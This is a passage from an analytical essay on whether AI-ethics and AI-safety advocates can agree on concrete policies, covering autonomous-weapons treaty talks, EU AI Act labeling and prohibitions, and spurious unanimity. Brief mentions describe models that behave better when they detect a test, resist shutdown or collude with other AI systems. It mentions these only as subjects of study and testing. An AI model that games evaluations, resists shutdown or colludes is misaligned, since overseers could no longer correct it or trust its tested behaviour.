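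In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access to selected organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

The safety faction can easily support such a decision. The ethics faction has more reason to hesitate, even though software attacks harm people today. It already fears the power of a few large companies, and here one of them decided which others could use an unusually powerful tool. The decision would also have made it harder for outside researchers to study whether the model discriminated against anyone. Both factions might vote for a rule requiring developers who withhold a dangerous model to let independent researchers test it. But neither the conference rules nor Anthropic's decision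 came from a joint campaign for such a policy.

Research norms are also easier to change than most policies. Conference organizers can adopt a rule one year and drop it the next without a legislature, as NeurIPS did. The factions could therefore use conferences to try out a measure before asking for a law. But companies can ignore a norm when a rival is about to release something similar.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons

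Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The ethics faction fears that these weapons will misidentify people from some racial groups more often than others, and that nobody will be accountable when they kill the wrong person. Many of its members also think it is degrading for a machine to decide who dies. The safety faction fears an arms race in which countries give machines more and more control, and a conflict that escalates before any officer can stop it.

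Both factions could vote for a treaty that forbids weapons from selecting and attacking people unless a human approves the attack. They could also vote to limit how long other autonomous weapons may operate and over how large an area. This combination of bans and limits is usually called a two-tier approach.

People in both factions have worked for a treaty for more than a decade. Human Rights Watch and other organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, objects to "digital dehumanisation" and has argued that autonomous weapons could reinforce racial bias. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, best known for its work on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", mainly on the grounds that a military AI arms race would be a bad idea.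 Thousands of AI researchers signed it. In 2017 the institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of cheap drones hunt people down.

Stix and Maas could therefore point to existing cooperation on this subject, but on other subjects they were mostly suggesting where cooperation might begin. However, much of the campaign's expertise comes from people who belonged to neither AI faction. Many of its lawyers and organizers had worked on earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs, and they would probably have opposed these weapons even without a wider debate about AI.

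Governments have broadly supported United Nations resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly passed its first, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. It passed two more with the same title, in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and in 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In 2026 another resolution received 163 votes in the disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

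These votes overstate the support for a treaty, because a government could vote for the 2025 resolution without committing to give up any weapon. The resolution called on governments to finish the elements of an "instrument", a word that covers both binding treaties and voluntary frameworks, "with a view to future negotiation". It did not start negotiations. In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called this approach modest and said it was extremely disappointed that the text did not reflect most countries' wish to begin negotiating urgently.

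The negotiations would have to begin outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention in Geneva since May 2014, but its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) accuses a handful of military powers, notably India, Israel, Russia and the United States, of exploiting this rule.

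In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument by the end of 2026. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to start negotiating from the group's draft. A year later the group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, as The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

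The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do next. By then Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort for a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty ban, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already covered such weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the 128 members gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, but put off deciding whether it would be binding.

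In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former official at the International Atomic Energy Agency, explains that the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument rather than "negotiate" one, and dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. The text settled little beyond how to continue talking, so a government that wants a ban and a government that wants none could both accept it.

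Even so, people disagreed about whether this was progress. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said the military powers had imposed many obstacles, but that a binding protocol "remains a possibility".

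Both views are reasonable. The previous mandate was to draft elements of an instrument, and the new one is to draft the instrument itself. But the experts still have to decide by consensus, so the countries that prevented negotiations in 2026 can also prevent a strong text in 2028.

The Geneva talks are a difficult case for the premise that experts gain influence by acting together. Campaigners from both factions wanted the same treaty, and they had the support of the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross. The campaigners probably helped persuade many of the 98 countries. But their unity could not change the voting rule, and the governments with the most to lose from a treaty were among the least likely to listen.

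Rauf thinks governments that want binding rules are increasingly willing to pursue them elsewhere, as they did with cluster bombs. After talks in Geneva stalled, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate separately in 2007, and they adopted a treaty the following year. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could come about the same way, although the countries that make the most advanced weapons might not be bound by it.

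The convention deals with conventional weapons, so no treaty under it would cover one of the safety faction's gravest worries, the use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In a separate statement in November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping said that humans should keep control over such decisions. The statement was short and not binding, but it came from two of the governments that matter most to the safety faction, while most support for the treaty comes from elsewhere.

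### Labels for AI-generated content

People can use AI to fake a politician's voice, produce thousands of false product reviews or make a sexual image of a classmate. The ethics faction worries about the victims of such fakes and about voters who believe them. The safety faction wants people to be able to recognize a crisis and respond sensibly. Stix and Maas use the term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to form reliable beliefs, and they expect both factions to value it. Some safety researchers fear that advanced AI systems will themselves deceive people on a large scale.

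"Combat disinformation" is too vague to vote on, but legislators can vote on a duty to label what AI produces. The European Union has done so in Article 50 of its AI Act, which contains several duties for different people:

- Companies that provide chatbots and similar systems must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Companies that provide systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that a computer can detect its origin.
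- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video, must disclose that it is artificial.
- Anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The article has exceptions for police work, and artists and satirists may disclose a deepfake in a way that does not spoil the piece. It does not require a machine-readable mark for ordinary editing, such as correcting grammar.

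Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states had agreed to give companies whose AI generators were already on sale before August until 2 December to start marking the output, one of the article's duties.

The European Commission also arranged for independent experts to write a voluntary code of practice explaining how companies could comply. The first draft appeared in December 2025. The experts did not think any single technique for marking content was reliable enough, so they proposed combining a digitally signed record attached to the file with an invisible watermark in the content. If someone removes the record, for example by taking a screenshot, the watermark may survive. They also wanted companies to offer free tools for detecting the marks.

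A rule like this is as durable as Stix and Maas hoped. The duty to mark a video does not depend on how realistic the video is, and when someone defeats a watermark, the experts can revise the technical details in the code without changing the general obligation in the statute.

But labels may help each faction less than it hopes. A propagandist can use a model that leaves no mark, or remove the mark, and a person can lie without using AI. Labels could also lead people to assume that every unlabeled video is real. In a 2020 study, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe false headlines without warnings.

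Knowing that AI wrote an argument also doesn't necessarily make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested this in 2025 with about 1,600 Americans, who read AI-written messages about public policy. Some were told that AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Most people believed the labels, but the labels made no significant difference to how much the messages persuaded them. This is a serious problem for people who support labels mainly to stop persuasive AI from manipulating the public. It matters less to the victim of a faked video, who wants people to know that the events never happened.

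The factions did not campaign equally for Article 50. The Commission included a duty to disclose deepfakes in its first proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, only three months after Stix and Maas published their paper. Consumer and digital-rights groups then commented on transparency throughout the negotiations. The safety faction did not object to labels, but it put more of its effort into rules for general-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks.

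The two camps cooperated more closely in an open letter on deepfakes in February 2024. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned about loss of control, and Joy Buolamwini, known for showing that facial-analysis systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. They wanted governments to punish people who knowingly create or spread harmful deepfakes and to make developers prevent their products from producing them. These requests were more demanding than labels, and they also covered the classmate in the faked sexual image, who gains very little from a note saying that the image is artificial.

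Labels can also serve purposes that both factions would reject. China has required visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025. Like other governments, China's has reasons to fight fraud, but it also censors what people publish, and a mark that identifies the service behind the content may help it do so. Advocates who support labels to keep public debate informed would want to know what information the mark contains and who can read it.

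### Limits on manipulation and surveillance

The fourth area is people's ability to make their own choices. The ethics faction objects to companies using personal data to influence customers, and to police being able to identify anyone in a crowd. It is especially concerned about people who already face close surveillance, such as migrants and racial minorities.

The safety faction has a more distant fear, which Stix and Maas call "value lock-in". One group might someday use advanced AI to keep its values in force indefinitely, so that later generations could not correct its mistakes. In the past, even oppressive governments depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders, and their leaders eventually died. A government with automated surveillance and obedient machines might depend on far fewer people. If it could also shape what its citizens wanted, they might never demand change.

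Article 5 of the EU AI Act is probably the most specific set of rules that serves both concerns. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and prohibits eight practices, most of them with conditions or exceptions:

| Prohibited use of AI | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in a way that seriously distorts their decisions | It must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to |
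| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behavior | The same test of harm |
| Scoring people by their social behavior or character | The score must lead to treatment that is unjustified, or in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | The ban covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Building facial-recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | None |
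| Inferring emotions at work or in schools | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation from people's bodies | Some sorting of lawfully acquired data, including by police |
| Identifying people from a distance, in real time and in public places, for police purposes | Searches for certain victims, serious threats and suspects in serious crimes |

In May 2026 EU negotiators also agreed to add a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent.

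In June 2023 the European Parliament voted separately on one of the most disputed points, whether to ban identifying people in real time in public places. It supported a complete ban and rejected exceptions proposed by conservative members. National governments insisted on exceptions in the negotiations that followed, and Parliament accepted them in the final law, which it approved in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

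Police can now use real-time identification to look for a kidnapped child, for example, or to prevent an imminent terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, the police can begin without approval but must request it within 24 hours. A member state can refuse to allow any of these uses.

Digital-rights groups feared that the exceptions would undermine the ban. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament gave them reason to worry by making it possible to ban Pride marches and allowing police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events. Attending a banned event was a minor offense, which is not among the crimes for which Article 5 allows real-time identification. But the ban does not cover police who compare recorded images with a database later, which can also identify the people who attended. Hungarian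 rights groups argued that the police could make the comparison quickly enough for it to count as real-time identification.

The most important exception for people who fear value lock-in is outside Article 5. The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. The agencies best able to help a government keep itself in power can therefore use methods that the law forbids employers to use. A company that trains a very capable model could also gain lasting power over society without engaging in any prohibited practice.

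The ban on manipulation is narrower than either faction might want. Suppose millions of people ask the same AI model for political advice, and each answer moves them very slightly toward its developer's opinions. It would be hard to show that any single answer seriously distorted someone's decision or caused significant harm, although together the answers might change an election. This would worry the safety faction because of who might gain power, and the ethics faction because people never agreed to the influence. The Future of Life Institute argued for a wider ban on manipulation while the EU was negotiating the law.

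Digital-rights groups did most of the advocacy on Article 5. European Digital Rights, a network of these groups, and its allies had been campaigning against facial recognition in public places since before the Commission published its proposal. They knew police systems in detail and were already organized in several countries. The safety faction contributed to part of the article for its own reasons, which is the kind of support Stix and Maas hoped for, but it did not make the bans its main cause.

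It is also unclear how much the safety faction should value these bans. They may prevent European police forces and companies from building some systems that a future government could abuse. But value lock-in could begin in any country that leads in AI, most obviously the United States or China, so someone who wants to prevent it may reasonably spend more time on who controls the most capable models than on these bans. The bans are clearly relevant to the ethics faction, because being misidentified by the police in a railway station is itself one of the harms it wants to prevent.

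### Policies or topics

Most entries on the 2021 list name topics rather than specific policies. "The global regulation of military uses of AI" could refer to a ban on autonomous weapons or to the voluntary norms the United States prefers. A policy on publishing research could require developers to release their models for others to inspect, or forbid them from doing so. The entry on autonomy comes closest to naming policies, since it mentions restrictions on certain tools, support for AI that preserves privacy, and rules for transparency and accountability. But Stix and Maas do not say which tools they would restrict or for whom.

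Stix and Maas presented the list as a brief survey, which was a reasonable place to start. In January 2021 the European Commission had not yet proposed the AI Act, so nobody could have endorsed its articles. But the list is weaker evidence for the proposal than it first appears, because it shows that both factions care about the same four subjects, while the argument requires them to want the same rule. Stix and Maas themselves raise the danger of agreeing on something too vague, so one worked-out example might have made a stronger case than four broad ones.

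The later measures partly answer this objection. A duty to mark AI-generated images and a ban on indiscriminately collecting photographs of faces are both precise, and someone in either faction could support them without changing their mind about AI. But they also suggest that agreement may not lead to much cooperation. The ethics faction did most of the campaigning for Article 5, with limited help from the safety faction. The two factions also have reasons to want different rules on releasing models.

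Autonomous weapons fit the proposal best. The two factions have different reasons for concern but can support the same prohibition, and people from both have worked for it for many years. The NeurIPS publication rules are a smaller example. Both factions contributed to the measure, which the organizers adopted and then weakened after a year. The EU's rules have had much more legal effect than either of these efforts, but they depended less on the factions acting together.

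The coalition's next decision about autonomous weapons may be harder than its earlier ones. If the Geneva talks fail again in 2028, members will have to decide whether to support a treaty without the United States and Russia. Such a treaty would be worth having for someone who wants to stop governments from letting machines kill people, even if it bound only half the world's countries, and it might shame some of the others. But it could leave the danger almost unchanged for someone who mainly fears a race between the most advanced militaries.

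## How such agreements fail

The campaigners against autonomous weapons could leave that question open while governments were still discussing a universal treaty. If they have to answer it in 2028, some may find that their allies wanted something else.

Stix and Maas concede that incompletely theorized agreements can fail in three ways. An agreement may break when circumstances change, because nobody set its boundaries. It may end a debate that would have produced a better policy. It may also settle on principles too vague to change what anyone does. People sometimes want the same policy only because they hold opposite beliefs about what it will do, a further problem that economists have studied but Stix and Maas do not discuss.

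### Agreements without boundaries

People who agree on a policy without discussing their reasons save time, but they don't learn which future questions would divide them. Stix and Maas therefore think such an agreement could break down if AI or its effects change enough.

Suppose the lawyer and the safety researcher succeed, and the legislature requires an outside audit before a developer may sell an AI model. A company then trains a very capable model and keeps it for its own use. The researcher wants to extend the law to this model, because people could lose control of it whether or not the company sells it. The lawyer knows of no job applicant the model could have rejected, and she does not want the few qualified auditors to spend a year inside one company. Neither has broken a promise, since they agreed only about models for sale, without discussing why the sale mattered.

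Something similar happened to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government created in November 2023 to test new models before and after release. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to loss of control, so both factions had a reason to welcome it. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the change, listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's subjects and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted critics including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects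 society.

The government denied that much had changed. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote in a statement published by UK Parliament that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He may have been right about how the staff spent their time. But the 2023 announcement listed risks without saying how much attention each would get, or who would have to consent before the institute dropped one. Anyone who had supported the institute because they were concerned about bias therefore had no commitment to point to. Since the promise came from a government rather than a coalition, the case illustrates the danger of an unstated scope better than a break between the factions.

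### Agreeing too soon

Stix and Maas call an incompletely theorized agreement a "stopgap". They think people need deeper debate in the long run, and they admit that a disagreement may look intractable when it is not. Two factions that rush to agree on policy X may cut off the conversation that would have led both to prefer policy Y.

For the lawyer and the researcher, policy X is an audit before sale. If they had talked longer about what they expected from audits, they might have preferred to make developers pay for any serious harm their models cause, as the blasting company had to pay for the cracked foundations. That would give the lawyer a way to compensate rejected applicants. The researcher would doubt that any payment could make up for a catastrophe, but he might think that having to pay for smaller accidents would make developers more careful. This policy is harder to pass once the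 audit law exists, because developers can argue that they should not have to pay for the faults of a model that an approved auditor passed, and legislators may think they have already dealt with the problem.

It is hard to know how often this happens, because nobody can observe the policy that people would have reached. Some debates would probably have produced very little. When experts with opposing views of AI risk worked together for months, their views ended up only slightly closer. But they were arguing about how dangerous AI is. The lawyer and the researcher could discover that they both prefer liability without changing their minds about the danger, since they would only have to compare what each policy would do.

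An incompletely theorized agreement requires people to leave out their theories, but they can still discuss what they know about the policy. Sunstein's judges discuss the explosives without discussing what accident law is for. AI advocates who leave out both their theories and what they know about the policy are more likely to agree on the wrong measure.

### From "responsible AI" to named tests

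Stix and Maas contrast a certification scheme that uses particular safety tests with the statement that developers should ensure "responsible AI development". They call an agreement that stops at such a statement the worst of both worlds, because people who seem to agree debate their principles less openly and get no policy in return. Many organizations had published such principles by 2021, and critics complained that the shared wording hid disagreement about what the principles required.

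The factions can make the same demand more precise in three steps:

| Demand | Who could accept it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should build AI responsibly | Both factions and almost every AI company | What a developer has to do |
| Independent testers must examine powerful AI models before sale | Both factions and some companies | Which models, which tests, and what follows a failure |
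| Testers must check named systems for named faults, such as discrimination in hiring software or help with biological weapons from the most capable models | Each faction, at least for its own tests | Mostly technical details, such as the pass mark |

A rule that companies should build AI responsibly is too vague for any company to clearly break. A demand for independent testing is specific enough for a company to oppose, and the factions can make it together even if their reasons differ.

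The lawyer and the researcher disagree when they have to choose which systems to test and what to test for. The lawyer wants testers to cover hiring software, including simple programs with no dangerous abilities, and to compare how often it rejects equally qualified men and women. The researcher wants them to concentrate on the most capable general models and to check whether a model would resist being shut down or help someone make a weapon. The two may also disagree about publishing the results. A rejected applicant needs the results to sue, but a detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could be dangerous. An agency with forty testers will have to postpone some of this work.

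The factions could put both sets of tests in one bill. But if the lawyer thinks the weapons tests are a waste of money and accepts them only to get her own, she has made a bargain, not an incompletely theorized agreement. The bargain may be worth making, but it is easier to undo because each faction has a reason to give up the other's tests when legislators want a cheaper bill.

In the European Union, people who had agreed on a general duty to assess risks later disagreed about which risks it should cover. The AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", and independent experts drafted a code of practice to explain how. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the third draft required companies to assess only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss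 of control; and harmful manipulation. The drafters moved discrimination to an optional list.

In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), advocacy groups objected that the draft had downgraded fundamental rights and the protection of children to voluntary measures. Legislators who had negotiated the AI Act also protested, telling the responsible European commissioner in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that this "was never the intention" of the deal. The drafters seem to have reasoned that discrimination does not come mainly from the abilities that distinguish the most powerful models. This is a serious argument, because a weak model can discriminate as easily as a strong one, but the resulting list serves the safety faction much better than the ethics faction.

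The final code, published in July 2025, kept the same four risks and added an instruction for companies to consider others, including risks to fundamental rights. The human-rights organization WITNESS, in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, welcomed this as a partial answer to the groups' demands. But IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that several members of the European Parliament still thought the code's risk assessment was too weak, and one wrote that the code narrowed the law.

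International discussions of AI safety face the same difficulty. In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, Tewari and Hickok (2026) describe a February 2026 meeting where participants noted broad agreement on transparency and preventing harm, but not on which harms to put first. The suggested solution was to work together on harms that communities already experience, without waiting for a shared concept of safety. That would produce something concrete, but it settles the dispute over priorities in the ethics faction's favor.

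Stix and Maas recommend keeping agreements close to concrete goals that people can act on. A concrete agreement is more valuable if the factions reach it, but it is also harder to reach, because they disagree more about specific tests than about testing in general.

### Agreement that depends on opposite beliefs

Economists usually assume that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. They call this the Pareto principle. The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued against it in a paper he wrote in 1997 and published much later.

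Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country whose people must decide whether they want a bridge to a richer neighbor, paid for by an international organization. One group expects the neighbor's goods and people to pour in and end the old way of life, which this group considers backward. The other group loves the old way of life and expects it to survive, because the country is too small to interest the neighbor's businesses. Everyone wants the bridge. Mongin thinks the organization should give this agreement no weight, and he calls it spurious unanimity.

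*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, or about 83%. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want to fight, although they cannot both be right. If they agreed that the odds were even, each would expect 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, and they would call off the duel.

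Two factions in AI policy could end up in a similar position. Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires a license to develop powerful AI. Faction A fears the power of large companies and hopes the license conditions will restrain them, so that smaller companies can compete. Faction B thinks a government can supervise three developers more easily than three hundred, and hopes the cost of a license will drive most developers out.

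Let q be the chance that the law concentrates the market in a few companies. Faction A gains 10 if it does not and loses 10 if it does. Faction B gains 10 if it does and loses 10 if it does not. A believes that q is 0.2 and B believes that it is 0.8:

- A expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.
- B expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.

Both factions campaign for the law, and a legislator sees two very different groups that each expect to benefit. But if they held the same belief about q, A would expect 10 − 20q and B would expect 20q − 10, which add up to zero for any value of q. If q is 0.6, for example, A expects to lose 2 and B expects to gain 2. They could never both expect to gain, so their alliance is a bet between them on what the market will do.

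The law may still be good. Gilboa and colleagues argue that society should not treat the men's agreement as a justification for the duel, but they do not argue that society should stop it. Likewise, the legislator may have good reasons of her own for licensing AI developers, but the joint support of A and B should not be one of them. Each faction is rational to support the law given its beliefs, but one of them will have helped to bring about what it fears.

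By contrast, a testing rule can keep the support of both A and B even if one of them changes its mind about how well the tests work. Let r be the chance that the required tests catch a serious fault before a model goes on sale. If they do, A gains 6 and B gains 10. If they don't, each loses 2 because of the cost and delay. A expects 6r − 2(1 − r) = 8r − 2, and B expects 12r − 2, so both expect to gain whenever r is above 0.25. Suppose A thinks r is 0.4 and B thinks it is 0.9. Both estimates are above 0.25, so both would still want the rule if either adopted the other's estimate.

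Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this difference into a formal test. Everyone must prefer the policy given their own beliefs, and there must be at least one belief they could all share and still all prefer it. Two people who bet on next year's oil price fail the test. An inventor who thinks her company has a 90% chance of success and an investor who thinks it has a 30% chance can pass, because at either estimate he would expect a profit and she would be glad to share the risk.

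The criterion is lenient because the shared belief does not have to be true. The factions' testing rule would meet it even if the tests were useless, since both factions would gain if the tests worked. Meeting the criterion therefore shows that a policy is a bet, but not whether it is a good policy.

Mongin goes further and counts any shared preference without shared reasons as spurious. In another version of his example, everybody knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The "cynics" want to be rid of the old way of life but would rather keep the poor uncomfortable, because comfortable people demand political rights. The "sentimentalists" want to help the poor and regret the loss of the old way of life. Each group favors the bridge because the effect it wants matters more to it than the effect it dislikes. Mongin argues that an outsider who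 relies only on these people's preferences and reasons cannot endorse the bridge, because the reasons conflict.

By this definition, almost every incompletely theorized agreement would be spurious, including the one that protects endangered species. But someone who hopes to find a medicine in an obscure plant doesn't mind if others feel an obligation to nature. Both are pleased when the plant survives, and neither has to be mistaken. Even the cynics and the sentimentalists know what they are getting and prefer it to having no bridge, as in most voluntary trades. Mongin's argument is much more convincing when the parties also hold conflicting beliefs, because then at least one of them will be disappointed. This is a concern for the AI factions, which often disagree about what AI and AI laws will do.

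People can also share a false belief because they have not compared what they know. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Each then says whether the number of white balls drawn is likely to be even (zero or two). Anyone who drew a white ball will assume that the other person drew a black one, and will answer no. If both drew white balls, they will both answer no and be wrong.

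Suppose the lawyer knows that companies leave embarrassing facts out of the documents they give auditors, but assumes that technical tests will reveal the problems. The researcher knows that a model may behave better when it detects a test, but assumes that the documents will reveal the problems. Each thinks the audit will work because of the part the other understands. They agree about the audit and even its chance of success, but a short conversation would show them that they are both too optimistic.

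The same difficulty affects a 2004 proposal by Gilboa and colleagues to apply the Pareto principle only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that this rule can still commit society to a choice that everyone would reject after pooling their private information.

### Whether silence keeps the factions apart

The lawyer and the researcher could compare more than audits. The March 2026 version of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study uses the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers to map what the two fields work on.

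Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh listed the risks that each field studies, 60 for ethics and 56 for safety, and made similar lists of remedies. One of them then assigned each paper up to three categories, first from its own field's lists and then from both fields' lists. The second round could show, for example, that an ethics paper dealt with a risk from the safety list. The classification is approximate because only one person did it and an abstract may leave out a concern that the paper discusses at length.

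Besides opaque models, poor benchmarks and weak governance, both fields study malicious use, the sources of training data, and systems that fail when conditions change. They often want different things from the same work:

| Shared subject | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining how a model works | So that people can hold someone accountable after a failure | So that developers can prevent the failure |
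| Benchmarks | Whether they measure fair treatment | Whether they measure reliability and dangerous abilities |
| Sources of training data | Accountability, copying, and illegal or abusive content | What a model memorizes and how well it handles new cases |
| Changing conditions | Whether a system stays fair | Whether a system keeps working |

Other subjects belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study software that manages workers, the environmental costs of AI, and people who cannot appeal against automated decisions. Safety researchers study AI that improves itself, AI systems that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer. Ethics researchers often consult the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do.

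Abstracts in AI safety and AI ethics have become more alike over the years, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that researchers who write with AI may just be starting to sound the same.

They distinguish four ways of handling the divide. In "radical confrontation", people mainly try to discredit the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it can also turn into personal attacks that drive newcomers away. People who choose disengagement avoid such attacks but keep their caricatures of each other. In compartmentalized coexistence, the fields share committees but talk past one another. In critical bridging, they discuss their differences while working on shared problems.

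When the parties to an agreement don't discuss their underlying reasons, they can easily slip into compartmentalized coexistence. For instance, the lawyer might write the discrimination tests and the researcher the weapons tests, with neither reading the other's work. But Sunstein's idea doesn't require this. Whether the AI factions are merely coexisting depends on how much they leave undiscussed. They can leave aside whether extinction matters more than injustice and still argue about what an auditor can detect.

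Critical bridging would help with some of these failures more than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest workshops for opponents, joint attempts to make models misbehave, and standards that both fields design. People who do these things are more likely to notice that they both prefer policy Y, and to compare the facts that make an audit look better than it is. They would also learn more about where their agreement ends, although nobody can foresee every change in AI. But these activities take time, and a legislature that is about to vote will not wait for them.

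Bridging would reveal spurious unanimity, but it could not turn it into real agreement. If A and B discussed the licensing law openly, they would discover that each was counting on an outcome the other feared, and one of them would probably leave. Discussing named tests may also only confirm that the factions want different ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that some of the two fields' goals may be incompatible. They want researchers to classify these disagreements to show where negotiation must replace bridging, but they do not offer a classification themselves.

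Their evidence shows that the two fields study many of the same problems, which is a reason to try bridging but not proof that it works. They admit that by concentrating on shared problems, they may have underestimated confrontation, especially where a compromise would weaken regulation. Some advocates refuse to cooperate at all for similar reasons.

### Remedies

The factions could prevent several of these failures by writing a fuller agreement, without trying to settle their theories.

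The lawyer and the researcher could start by stating the scope of their agreement. In a page or two, they might write that they support audits of models for sale, that they have not agreed about models a company keeps for itself, and that either may oppose the bill if legislators remove the tests for discrimination or weapons. If they cannot write this, they probably agree on less than they thought.

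A review date would help when circumstances change, but the factions have to decide what happens if the review fails. If the law then expires, its opponents can get rid of it by delaying, but if it continues, an outdated law may survive for years. A sensible law would make the duty to allow audits permanent and let the list of tests expire unless an agency renews it each year. Since AI can change a great deal in a year, some events should also trigger a review, such as a company training a powerful model it does not intend to sell.

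Reviewing each part of an agreement separately would keep a dispute over one part from reopening the rest. WITNESS supports this approach for the European code of practice, whose three sections cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

A judge who accepts a result but not the court's reasons can write a concurring opinion. AI advocates could similarly add a short statement to a joint letter, with each faction explaining what it expects the policy to do. A legislator who read it would know that the lawyer and the researcher were making different claims about audits, and would not be surprised if new evidence changed only one of their minds. But opponents could quote these explanations, so a coalition might prefer to have its factions exchange them privately before it announces the agreement.

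A record of dissent can include objections only from people who take part. At the meeting Tewari and Hickok describe, practitioners who help victims of online harm complained that people with such direct experience rarely have a meaningful role in discussions of AI safety. If nobody consults them, their objections will be missing from both the record and the policy.

As Gilboa and colleagues note in the 2013 paper, their test for a bet requires only knowing what each party gains or loses in each outcome, so the factions do not have to reveal how likely they think any outcome is. Before supporting the licensing law, A and B could each write down what would count as success five years later. A would write that many companies were competing, and B that only a few were left. They could then look for a law that does not depend on the number of companies, such as the testing rule, or campaign separately.

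## Objections from advocates on both sides

Many advocates in both factions do not want an agreement, however well it is written. Critics in the ethics faction mostly object to how much attention extreme risks receive. Critics in the safety faction worry that any policy both factions could support would do too little about those risks.

### The pause letter and the reply to it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reprinted the letter, including its question of whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

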